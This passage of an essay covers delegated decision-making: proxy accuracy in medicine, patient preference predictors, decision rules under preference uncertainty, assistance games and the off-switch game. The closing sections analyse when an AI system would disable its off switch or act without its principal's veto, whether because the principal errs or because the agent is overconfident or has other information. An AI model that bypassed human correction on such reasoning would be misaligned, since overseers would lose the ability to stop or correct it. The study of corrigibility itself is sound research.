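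Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), draw on agency law. They compare the problem of an AI system with an incomplete objective to implied authority, the part of actual authority that covers acts the principal never named. They find that computer scientists have worked on this problem but have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with. Both matter more once a system can buy things as well as recommend them.

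Calling an agent a "fiduciary" doesn't tell a developer which standard to build in. Erickson compares the agent to doctors and guardians, who look after a person's interests, whereas DeMott treats the agent as an extension of the principal. If a user tells a shopping agent to buy vapes, an agent on DeMott's model buys them, provided that the sale is lawful. An agent that puts the user's best interests first has a reason to refuse. For competent adults, I think DeMott's model is the better starting point when a system acts on instructions, for the same reason that the manager shouldn't fell the cedar. Both models include rules against hidden conflicts, so developers could adopt those rules without choosing between the models.

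Getting those rules to apply may be harder than agreeing on them. DeMott discusses a case against Priceline, a travel website that let customers bid for hotel rooms. Priceline accepted a bid only when it could get the room for less, and it kept the difference without telling the customer. The customers argued that Priceline was their agent and so had no right to a secret profit. They lost because the court did not accept that it was their agent. A company whose AI system books hotels might try the same defense, but disclaiming the duty in its terms of service wouldn't be enough, because American courts look at whether one party acts on the other's behalf and under the other's control, whatever the parties call the arrangement. A system that takes instructions from its user throughout the booking seems to come closer to meeting that test than Priceline did.

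## How well can an agent predict what the principal wants?

The manager has to predict something about the owner, whether he follows a reasonable reading of her note or tries to decide as she would have. Much of the evidence on how well people do this comes from medicine. Researchers describe an illness to a patient who can still make decisions and ask what treatment she would want. They then give the same description to the relative who would decide for her and ask for a prediction of her answer.

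*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the results of a systematic review of 16 such studies. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, which gave 19,526 pairs of answers to compare. The proxies predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment the patient would need to stay alive. In one, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, and the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. The proxy has to predict whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped. Proxies chosen by patients did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint by default, and in several studies doctors did worse than the proxies.

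Later work found similar average accuracy, with a wide spread. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a median accuracy of 71%, with about half of the studies between 64% and 75%. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 older people in Switzerland believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners reported. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% were exactly right. 42% couldn't tell whether choosing where to die was important to their partner.

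More than 80% of these people thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. The average score on eleven questions about the end of life was 5.1, and people who said they knew their partner's wishes very well scored only 0.66 points higher than people who said they didn't.

### What hypothetical scenarios can show

These studies test whether a proxy can reproduce the answer a patient gives today, when both have read the same description. They can't show what the patient would want once she was ill, because by then nobody can ask her. If she gave the question only a minute's thought, the proxy is also trying to match an answer she might not give again.

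Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that proxies do worse in real cases, since a frightened or grieving relative may reason less clearly and take in fewer of the medical facts. But a real proxy can also question the doctors, talk to the patient's family and take time to decide, so proxies could do better or worse in real cases. Proxies also may not act on their predictions. Some experiments have found that people choose more cautiously for others than they predict those others would choose for themselves.

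Proxies may make some mistakes because they picture the illness differently from the patient, not because they misjudge the patient. Clayton and colleagues cite an experiment with 14 pairs in which some proxies watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia and the rest heard only a verbal description. All eight who saw the video predicted correctly, compared with a third of the others. The sample is tiny, but the same problem occurs outside hospitals. If the owner says she wants the hedges "tidy", the manager may know her well and still picture a different result.

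### Why 96% agreement can mean very little

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of them there for a stroke, along with the friend or relative each had brought. In the first scenario, the patient had a stroke and could receive either a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. The friend or relative gave the same answer as the patient in 192 of the 200 pairs (96%).

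Nearly everyone wanted the drug, though, so most answers would have matched even if the proxies had known nothing about the patients. In 191 pairs both said yes, and in one pair both said no. In four pairs only the patient said yes, and in another four only the proxy did. So 195 of the 200 patients (97.5%) wanted the drug, and 195 proxies said yes. If the proxies had given the same number of yeses at random, both would be expected to say yes in 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% of pairs and both to say no in 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.06%, for a total of 95.12% agreement by chance.

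Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for improvement the proxies used. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.96 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512) ≈ 0.18.

A proxy who had never met the patient and always said yes would have been right 195 times, three more than the actual proxies. The same holds for the other scenarios, which offered a procedure to remove the clot and places in two clinical trials. The third column below gives the score for always giving the patients' most common answer.

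| Choice offered | Proxies who matched | Most common answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Drug or clot removal | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Drug or standard trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Drug or adaptive trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the proxies, who didn't know in advance which answer would be the most common. Bryant and colleagues also warn against relying on kappa here, since it comes out low whenever almost everybody gives the same answer. They prefer AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.96 for the first scenario. The 96% figure measures how often patients would get the treatment they would have chosen, but whether proxies can recognise an unusual patient has to be judged from the five patients who refused the drug, of whom the proxies identified one. Five is far too few for a firm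 estimate. If the proxies had recognised one more refuser and wrongly predicted one fewer refusal, kappa would have been 0.38.

The proxies were also poor at judging when their predictions were unreliable. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average confidence that they had matched the patient was 8.4 in the first scenario and 7.5 in the last, although agreement fell by almost half between the two.

An owner could make the same mistake about her manager. If she would approve 95% of repairs, a manager who approves them all will agree with her 95% of the time. She can't tell from that record whether he would have hesitated before draining the pond.

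### Guessing from oneself

One explanation for proxies' mistakes is projection, attributing your own preferences to someone else. Meier and colleagues note that proxies who predicted wrongly in the earlier studies had frequently done this. Bryant and colleagues cite studies in which proxies often relied on their own preferences and refused to enter patients in research that the patients would have joined.

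A proxy can predict fairly accurately by projecting his own wishes onto the patient. Suppose 80% of patients would want a treatment, 20% would refuse it, and the proxies' own wishes divide in the same way. A proxy who knows nothing about the patient and gives his own answer will match hers 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. This happens to equal the average in the review by Shalowitz and colleagues, so a proxy could reach that average without knowing anything about the patient. A proxy who knew what most people want and always gave that answer would score 80%.

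Projection is reasonable when you have no better information, because your own preference is evidence about what people want, though from only one person.

Proxies seem to fall back on their own preferences when they run out of other evidence. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, asked 12 couples near Nottingham to accept or refuse a burdensome treatment without which the patient would die, once for themselves and once for their partner. The chance of success ranged from 90% to 10%, and a failed treatment could leave the patient dead, bedbound or unaware. In interviews afterwards, participants overwhelmingly said they had tried to do what their partner would want. When they weren't sure what that was, they drew on past experience or on what they would choose for themselves.

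In a study by Batteux and colleagues, people choosing for their partner accepted treatment at a chance of success about nine percentage points lower, on average, than they required for themselves, because they wanted to give the partner a better chance of living. These choices also differed more from the partner's own when failure meant disability than when it meant death. The sample was small, and the researchers excluded one couple with unusual views from the calculations. Even so, couples who had been together for 41 years on average made these errors.

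### Does talking about it help?

Two reviews disagree about whether proxies predict a patient's wishes more accurately when the two people have discussed them in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues report that discussion made no difference to accuracy in the studies they reviewed. Clayton and colleagues, whose review covers later work and some of the same studies, found five studies that support discussion. In one, by Sulmasy and others in 1994, proxies in 50 pairs were on average 29% more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences. In a second, with 300 pairs, detailed talk about end-of-life care nearly doubled the odds of a correct prediction. Matheis-Kraft and a co-author found that proxies did better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher.

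The largest studies in the review, however, did not find that discussion made proxies more accurate. Moorman and co-authors analysed 2,750 pairs and found that discussion made proxies less uncertain but no less likely to be wrong. In a second analysis, neither informal conversations nor a formal power of attorney for health care was associated with more accurate predictions.

The results may differ partly because the studies counted different things as a conversation. Participants in Sulmasy's larger study were asked about detailed discussion with the proxy, and the proxies in Matheis-Kraft's study had just heard the patient explain what mattered to her. A large survey is more likely to count a remark over dinner or a signed form. Reports of past conversations are also unreliable. In another study in the review, patients and proxies disagreed a quarter of the time, on average, about whether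 a particular planning step had taken place. Couples who talk in detail may also understand each other better for other reasons, so a link between talking and accuracy doesn't show that talking improves accuracy.

The evidence seems to favour specific conversations over general ones, but it isn't conclusive. Moorman's result is a concern either way, because a conversation that removes a proxy's doubts without correcting his mistakes could make him less likely to check.

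### Financial advisers and their own portfolios

Financial advisers have more practice than relatives, and they can ask standard questions about age, income and tolerance for risk. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) examined whether advisers in Canada use the answers. The 2017 version was based on transaction records for 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients from 1999 to 2012, according to Alpha Architect's summary for investors, also titled *Retail Financial Advice* (2017).

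*Retail Financial Advice* compared two ways of explaining why some clients held riskier portfolios than others, or kept more of their money in Canada. One used the client's characteristics, including risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and financial sophistication. The other used only the adviser's identity, and it explained considerably more. The adviser's influence remained important after the researchers controlled for fixed differences between clients, which amounts to comparing the same client under different advisers. This suggests that the result isn't simply due to cautious clients picking cautious advisers. The adviser's own asset allocation also strongly predicted what their clients held.

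Clients paid 2.5% a year for this advice, 1.5 percentage points more than for a life-cycle fund, which moves its holders from shares to bonds as they get older and uses no other information about them. The advisers knew many other facts about their clients but acted on few of them.

An adviser may put everyone in shares because he likes risk, or because he expects shares to do well. In the first case he projects his own preference onto clients, while in the second he acts on a belief about the market, which might be mistaken but isn't about what the client wants. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found strong evidence of mistaken beliefs. Advisers traded often, chased recent returns and bought expensive, actively managed funds for themselves as well as for their clients. According to CXO Advisory's summary of a 2017 draft, which covered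 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients, passive funds made up only 1.2% of the average adviser's portfolio and 1.5% of the average client's. Advisers' net returns, measured against standard market benchmarks, were −3% a year, about as bad as their clients'.

These advisers kept holding expensive portfolios after they had left the industry and had nobody to impress, so they were not merely selling clients what paid a commission. Alpha Architect's *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* points out that Canadian law placed no fiduciary duty on them, but such a duty would probably not have helped much. An adviser who puts his own savings into a fund has no conflict of interest to disclose when he recommends it, and he can sincerely believe he is acting in the client's best interests.

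### Predicting preferences by statistics

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a predictor that uses no information about the individual. They used opinion surveys to write a simple rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate, and refuses it otherwise. In the scenarios from the earlier studies that gave enough detail to apply the rule, it matched the patients' answers 78.5% of the time, and the proxies matched them 78.4% of the time. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the excluded ones.

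On average, relatives predicted no more accurately than a one-sentence rule about people in general. They could still add information, because they may be right about different patients from those the rule gets right. Applying the rule also took some judgment, since many scenarios gave no odds of recovery and the researchers had to classify the descriptions as hopeful or not.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and find out which characteristics go with which answers. The predictor would then estimate the probability that a particular patient would accept a treatment. Starke and colleagues built one in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model used only demographic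 data, a second used data that medical records are likely to contain, and a third added more detail about the person's preferences. All three predicted whether a person would want resuscitation after their heart or breathing stopped more accurately than the person's own partner did. The best accuracy was 70.6%.

That is an improvement on partners, but like the stroke study's result, it should be compared with giving the same answer for everyone. In the sample that Meier and colleagues took from the same Swiss survey, 63% wanted resuscitation, so always predicting yes would have been right for about 63% of people. The samples differ, but the model's advantage over always predicting yes looks closer to seven or eight percentage points than to twenty.

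Language models could in principle learn from a person's own choices. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 50 synthetic patients they had constructed from real cancer patients' responses (*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*). After 28 sample answers from a patient, it predicted new choices between two treatments with 70.5% accuracy. When they varied the number of samples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

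*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that showing language models 20 of a person's moral choices about which patient should receive a kidney produced little or no systematic improvement in predicting that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices predicted the others with 82% accuracy, or 76% when people could also answer that they were undecided. So the examples contained useful information about the person, but the language models failed to extract it from their prompts.

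### Is a personalised predictor unnecessary or unhelpful?

Critics of Rid and Wendler's predictor objected that a guess based on a patient's age and religion doesn't respect her as an individual, even if it is right. In response, Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers would fine-tune (further train) a language model on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and perhaps interviews. Doctors and relatives could then ask it what she would want.

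*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani 2026) presents a dilemma for this proposal. If the patient's writings show what she wanted, her family can read them and doesn't need a model. Reading them is also better, because training strips out the date, the recipient and whether she was joking. If her writings don't show what she wanted, the model will still produce an answer, using patterns learned from other people. That answer is the impersonal guess the critics had objected to, though it may now be phrased the way the patient wrote.

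Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. For most of her life she belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she repeated this view in many messages. More recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she still professed it to her family because she feared their judgement. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the view that appears most often. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that returns Alice's statements on both sides, with dates and sources, for her family and doctors to weigh.

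In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), published a month before Marchegiani's paper, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer related objections. They regard a model's tendency to fall back on other people's views as a technical problem that developers can reduce by training the model differently. A model could also give a reason for its prediction, such as an email in which the patient said she would hate to live as a friend's father did after his stroke, and the family could judge how much weight to give the email. They think the model should be compared with relatives, who are wrong about a third of the time, or with having no relative to consult.

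The point about reasons is weaker than it looks, because a language model can invent an email, and Marchegiani argues that nobody can currently trace a fine-tuned model's answer reliably to a particular message. The family would have to search for the original email, which her tool would already do. The comparison with relatives is stronger, but it also counts against her proposal, because the relatives who now predict badly would also be the ones weighing Alice's statements.

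The dilemma also leaves out a common case, in which a person has left many weak clues but no direct statement. Suppose the manager finds nothing about ponds in the owner's letters, but learns that she has five times turned down large sums of money to change something her parents made. No single refusal settles what he should do about the pond, but together they make it much less likely that she would want it drained. The kidney study suggests that this kind of inference can work, since the fitted network did well on choices the person had never made. Marchegiani's argument is therefore more convincing against a chatbot trained on old emails than against personal prediction in general. However, the study used 20 neatly structured choices, and few people leave such orderly evidence of their preferences.

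Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to language models, which then answered a social survey as those people. The models matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the models matched 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of them. Both sides also draw on the 85% figure, but they treat it as plain accuracy. Marchegiani describes the models as right 84% of the time, and Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy would far exceed that of most relatives.

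Earp and colleagues face a harder problem in deciding what counts as a correct prediction. If a patient is terrified of needles, they want a P4 to base its prediction on her deeper values rather than her fear. But they also propose to test it by comparing its predictions with the choices people say they would make. If the P4 predicted from her deeper values that she would want an injection, but she said she would refuse it, the prediction would count as wrong.

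Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, would put more of the effort into helping people record their wishes while they still can. They argue that a deliberate instruction is better evidence than an inference, and is also an act of choice, which even a perfect prediction is not. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write such instructions, and that a recent summary of the research found no evidence that advance planning makes patients more likely to get the care they wanted. The owner of the estate wrote a page of notes before she left, but they didn't help with the pond.

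## How should an agent choose while it is unsure what the principal wants?

Even a good predictor of someone's wishes gives only probabilities, and the manager still has to act on them. Suppose an avenue of old lime trees hides the river from the house, and the owner's notes don't mention trees. She learned to ride a bicycle under them, but she has also complained for years that she can't see the river from her drawing room. The manager thinks there is a 0.3 probability that she loves the trees and a 0.7 probability that she wants the view. Cutting them down is worth −100 to her if she loves the trees and +60 if she wants the view. Keeping them is worth 0 either way.

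### Averaging over what she might want

The basic rule treats uncertainty about preferences like uncertainty about the weather. The agent lists the utility functions the principal might have, gives each one a probability, and works out every option's expected utility (EU) under each function. He then takes the option with the highest weighted average:

value of an option = p₁ × EU₁ + p₂ × EU₂ + …

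Felling the avenue has an expected value of 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 60 = 12, and keeping it has an expected value of 0. If the manager has to decide today and can't find out more, he should fell it.

This rule doesn't always favour the more likely wish. If felling were worth −200 to an owner who loves the trees, its average value would drop to −18 and the manager should keep them, even though she probably wants the view. The rule is also sensitive to the probabilities. With the original numbers, felling has the higher average only while the chance that she loves the trees is below 60/160, or 0.375. Relatives and friends turned out to be poor judges of how accurate their own predictions were, so a manager should be uneasy if his decision to fell an avenue depends on having put that chance at 0.3 rather than 0.4.

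### Putting the possibilities on one scale

The average is meaningful only if the −100 and the +60 are in the same units. Measuring her utilities with lotteries leaves the zero and the unit arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The choice of zero doesn't affect the manager's decision, because adding 500 to every outcome under one utility function raises every option's average by the same amount. But the choice of unit can affect it. If he multiplies all the tree-lover's numbers by ten, she would still make the same choices between lotteries, but the average for felling falls from 12 to −258.

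Rescaling each function so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1 is an inadequate repair, because with only two options it always favours the more likely wish, however much is at stake. Here felling averages 0.7 and keeping averages 0.3, and an owner who would be heartbroken gets no more weight than one who would be mildly pleased.

The manager can do better because both utility functions are guesses about the same woman, and they probably match for most of her life. Suppose losing a barn full of hay would upset her equally whether or not she loves the limes. He can then use the hay as his unit and ask how many barnfuls she would give up to save the avenue if she loves it, or to be rid of it if she doesn't. This works less well the more the guesses differ. If he isn't sure that she still cares about farming at all, the hay may also be worth different amounts to her, and he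 needs another unit whose value is the same under both guesses. Formal models of assistance usually avoid the problem by putting all the possible utilities on one scale from the start.

### Minimising the worst regret

A manager who doesn't trust his estimate of 0.3 could use minimax regret, a rule that needs no probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse off it leaves the principal than the best option would have. If he fells the avenue and she loves it, the regret is 100. If he keeps it and she wants the view, the regret is 60. Under minimax regret, he chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, so he keeps the avenue.

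The rule is cautious, but it ignores how likely he thinks each preference is. He would keep the limes even if he were 99% sure that she wanted them gone, even though felling them would then average 58.4. It doesn't avoid the problem of scale either, since it compares 100 with 60.

Minimax regret can also change its recommendation when an option it rejects is added. Suppose a contractor offers to fell the avenue and dig a large ornamental lake, which would be worth 150 to an owner who wants the view and −400 to one who loves the trees. If the owner wants the view, the regret from keeping the trees is now 150, and the regret from felling them without a lake is 90. If she loves the trees, the regret from felling them without a lake is still 100, so felling now has a lower worst regret than keeping them. The lake has a worst regret of 400. The manager therefore rejects the lake but fells the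 avenue, which he would have kept if the contractor had not made the offer.

Averaging avoids this, since the lake averages −15 and doesn't change the other two averages. Minimising *average* regret gives the same answer as maximising average utility. Felling has an average regret of 30 and keeping has 42, so the difference is still 12. Minimising worst regret is more defensible when the agent has almost nothing to base probabilities on, but a manager who has worked for someone for years usually knows more than that.

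### What waiting is worth

If the manager could never learn more about what the owner wants, his uncertainty wouldn't affect his behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent in that position can replace all the possible utility functions with their average and act exactly as before. The manager would treat the owner as someone known to value felling at 12. But this shortcut fails if he may find out what she wants, because no single owner with fixed wishes would be both delighted and appalled by the same felling.

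Suppose the principal will tell the agent what she wants when she comes home. If she loves the trees, he will keep them, and if she wants the view, he will cut them down then.

| | She loves the trees (0.3) | She wants the view (0.7) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell now | −100 | 60 | 12 |
| Keep for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait until he knows | 0 | 60 | 42 |

Waiting is worth 42 before subtracting any loss from the delay, which is 30 more than felling the avenue today. So he should wait unless that loss would be more than 30, perhaps because she misses a summer of the view or the tree surgeon raises his price. He doesn't need to be sure of learning her wish. If the chance of learning it is only one in five, and he otherwise follows his best guess, waiting is worth 0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 12 = 18, which is still better than felling today if the loss from the delay is less than 6.

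Waiting helps because he can keep the avenue this year and still fell it next year, but if he fells it this year, nobody now living will see it grow back. Economists call the value of being able to decide later "option value". It depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how unsure he is. Suppose he has the same doubts about whether she wants the meadow mown. Grass grows back, so mowing it against her wishes is worth −5 instead of −100. Waiting then gains only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so he should probably mow it.

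Doing nothing can also close off options. When the cedar was leaning over the cottage, the owner could have lost the building if the manager hadn't acted, and an offer for a field expires if nobody answers it. The manager has to consider what each option, including doing nothing, would prevent the owner from choosing later.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues build a method of assistance around this idea. Their assistant tries to increase a person's "empowerment", roughly how much control she has over what happens next, instead of inferring her goal. In their example, a person faces four closed doors. A robot that guesses her goal may open door B when she wanted another one. A robot that considers her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

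That is useful when the agent can't even list the likely goals, or when people don't behave as his model predicts. But control is only a stand-in for what someone wants. A manager who maximised it might leave the cottage empty all year so the owner could do anything she liked with it, and she would lose the rent.

### Assistance games

The avenue needs only one decision, but over a year the manager makes hundreds, and he learns about the owner from some of them. An assistance game models the whole sequence. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which a human and an assistant act in a shared environment to maximise the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the assistant starts with only a probability for each possible value. Because they share the same reward, the assistant's only difficulty is that he doesn't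 know θ.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a framework for choosing actions when part of the world's state is hidden. The planner keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses actions for their effects on both the world and what it will know later. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) treats helping someone as a POMDP in which only that person's goal is hidden. The assistant can see the person's actions, which are evidence about her goal.

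Suppose the manager sends the owner a photograph of the limes in leaf, and she asks for a print to hang on her wall. He thinks she would do this with probability 0.8 if she loved the trees and 0.2 if she wanted them gone. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she loves them rises from 0.3 to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

Felling the avenue now averages about −41, so he should keep it unless he learns something else.

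In Fern and colleagues' model, the person acts according to a fixed pattern and the assistant interprets it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, also allows the principal to act strategically. An owner who knows that her manager looks for clues might ask for the print because he will learn something from the request. Hadfield-Menell shows that a principal who teaches can be much easier to help than one the assistant only observes and imitates. The planning problem still resembles a POMDP, but how the assistant interprets her actions now depends on why she chose them.

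### Why not learn first and act afterwards?

Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that an assistant that learns what the principal wants and acts within a single plan can do better than one that separates the two jobs. In the simpler, separated design, one part of the system works out what the principal wants, and another part then pursues it.

In one of their examples, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. If it had to settle her preferences before doing anything, it would have to either guess the filling or wait until she came home to start. The manager can likewise clear the brambles beneath the avenue, which the principal would want done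 whether or not the limes stay.

An agent that learns preferences while acting on them can also judge which ones are worth learning. A system designed only to learn the owner's preferences might ask where she would hide if Martians landed, since the answer is part of her utility function. An assistant who is also planning the year's work can see that the answer is unlikely to affect anything he does. He can also learn from what she does while he is helping. Similarly, a robot that sees someone getting out flour and butter can fetch the mixing bowl without first being taught her baking habits.

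In principle, the combined assistant can't do worse than one who spends the first month on questions, because he could choose that plan too. But this compares ideal planners. Shah and colleagues deliberately asked whether the best possible assistant would behave well, not how to build one. Training a neural network to get good results, as is done with current AI, doesn't guarantee that the network assigns probabilities to what its user might want or plans to learn more.

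### How hard is it to assist someone optimally?

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best way to assist can be extremely hard, even when the effects of every action are certain. Deciding whether any plan for the assistant reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a vast amount of time. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all such problems.

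The proof turns assistance into a logic puzzle. The person secretly picks one clause from a long logical formula and wants to make it true. She and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false, and she sets hers at random. Since the assistant doesn't know which clause she picked, he can be certain of success only if he can make every clause true however she sets her variables. Determining whether he can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

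In some cases, a person's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to use the information. Fern and colleagues call these cases "pathological", and few people ask for help in this way. The owner of an estate usually reveals her goal sooner.

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, found a simple rule that does well when the person can ignore unhelpful offers without loss. Suppose a computer suggests folders as a user looks for the right place to save a file. Under the rule, each suggestion is the one that would suit the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their initial probabilities. Each time she rejects a suggestion, the total initial probability of the goals still possible falls by at least half. With eight equally likely goals, she will reject at most three suggestions, and with 1,024,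 at most ten.

Starting with the wrong probabilities does limited damage here. Suppose a user wants one of four folders, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the assistant knows these probabilities, Fern and Tadepalli's bound on the expected number of rejected suggestions is 1.75. If it assumes all four folders are equally likely, the bound rises only to 2.

Under this rule, the agent plans only one step ahead. This works because the principal loses nothing by rejecting a suggestion. The manager can use the same approach when he sends the owner sketches for a new gate, but not when he chooses which trees to fell, because she can't reject his choice once the trees are down.

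Approximate methods also work on larger problems than the hardness result might suggest. Fern and colleagues' assistants substantially reduced people's effort in two game-like tasks and in finding folders on a computer, with modest computation. *AssistanceZero* reports that most earlier experiments with assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, while its own environment, based on the building game Minecraft, has about 10⁴⁰⁰. Its assistant combines planning with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and rewards, and it significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building. However, an assistant asked to keep an estate "as I would like it" would have less fixed rules to work with than in Minecraft, and success would be harder to recognise than a finished building.

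### Giving the principal a veto

The manager could tell the owner that he plans to fell the avenue and let her stop him, instead of waiting for her to volunteer her opinion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this choice in a game between a human and a robot with an off switch, to find out when the robot would leave the switch working. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A robot that is certain of its objective may have a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the objective while it is off.

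Let U be the action's value to the principal, with 0 for doing nothing. A principal who knows U and chooses correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so she always gets the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, that is at least as good as U and at least as good as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value the agent expects if he gives her a veto. The right side is the value he expects from the better of acting and abstaining on his own. For the avenue, this gives 42 ≥ 12. The veto avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30 compared with felling the avenue at once, and brings an expected gain of 0.7 × 60 = 42 compared with leaving it alone. His incentive to defer is the smaller figure, 30, because his best alternative is to fell.

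This is the same 30 that he gained by waiting. Her veto is valuable because he learns from it whether U is positive or negative, and accurate information can't make a single decision-maker worse off on average if getting it has no downside. The inequality is strict whenever he thinks she might answer either way. Even if he were 95% sure she wanted the view, he would prefer to let her decide, provided asking had no downside and she never made a mistake.

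### When the principal makes mistakes

Both conditions can fail. The cost of asking can be set against the 30, but the principal's errors change the inequality itself. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) represents her fallibility by a single probability that she acts rationally. A simple version for the avenue is to suppose that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. If she loves the trees and mistakenly lets him go ahead, she loses 100. If she wants the view and mistakenly stops him, she gets 0. The veto is then worth

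(1 − e) × 42 + e × (−30) = 42 − 72e.

If she is wrong more than about 42% of the time, giving her a veto is worth less than 12, and he does better by felling the avenue without asking. If she decides by tossing a coin, the veto is worth 6, half of what felling is worth, because she lets him go ahead half the time regardless of her wishes.

The surer an agent is of what the principal wants, the fewer mistakes he should tolerate from her before acting alone. If the probability that she loves the trees were 0.05, felling them would be worth 52 on average and giving her a veto would be worth 57 − 62e, so he should act alone if she errs more than about 8% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler has little idea of when to stop it, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big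 red off switch.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the chance that the principal allows an action rise smoothly with its value. If the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², his gain from deferring is

σ² × R − |μ| × C.

R measures how strongly the principal's permission responds to the action's true value, U, and C is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. Greater uncertainty and a more discerning principal favour deferring to her. A strong expectation about U favours acting alone, particularly if she often overrules the agent.

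*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who tells a robot something about her preferences before it decides whether to defer to her. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants, and even that may not be enough. This supports building systems that represent their own uncertainty, but not relying on uncertainty alone to keep people in control, because a system that comes to see its users as highly irrational has a reason to ignore them and may be wrong about them.

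Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify, is that the agent in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision. An agent with other sources of information might prefer to disable the off switch, investigate for itself and then decide. Similarly, the manager might read the owner's diaries and decide about the avenue without ever mentioning it to her.

### When the agent starts with the wrong beliefs

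All these calculations use the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.3 chance that the owner loves the trees, but the manager is overconfident and puts it at 0.01. He thinks a veto would save her 1 on average. If getting her to consider the question would take 5 off that gain, then by his own estimate he follows the rule correctly by felling the avenue without asking. With a 0.3 chance, however, asking would have gained her 30 − 5 = 25 on average.

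Too little confidence makes him useless in a different way, because he asks her about every lightbulb. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who could set a robot's uncertainty. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Telling an assistant to doubt everything might therefore make it safer, but would also make it less useful.

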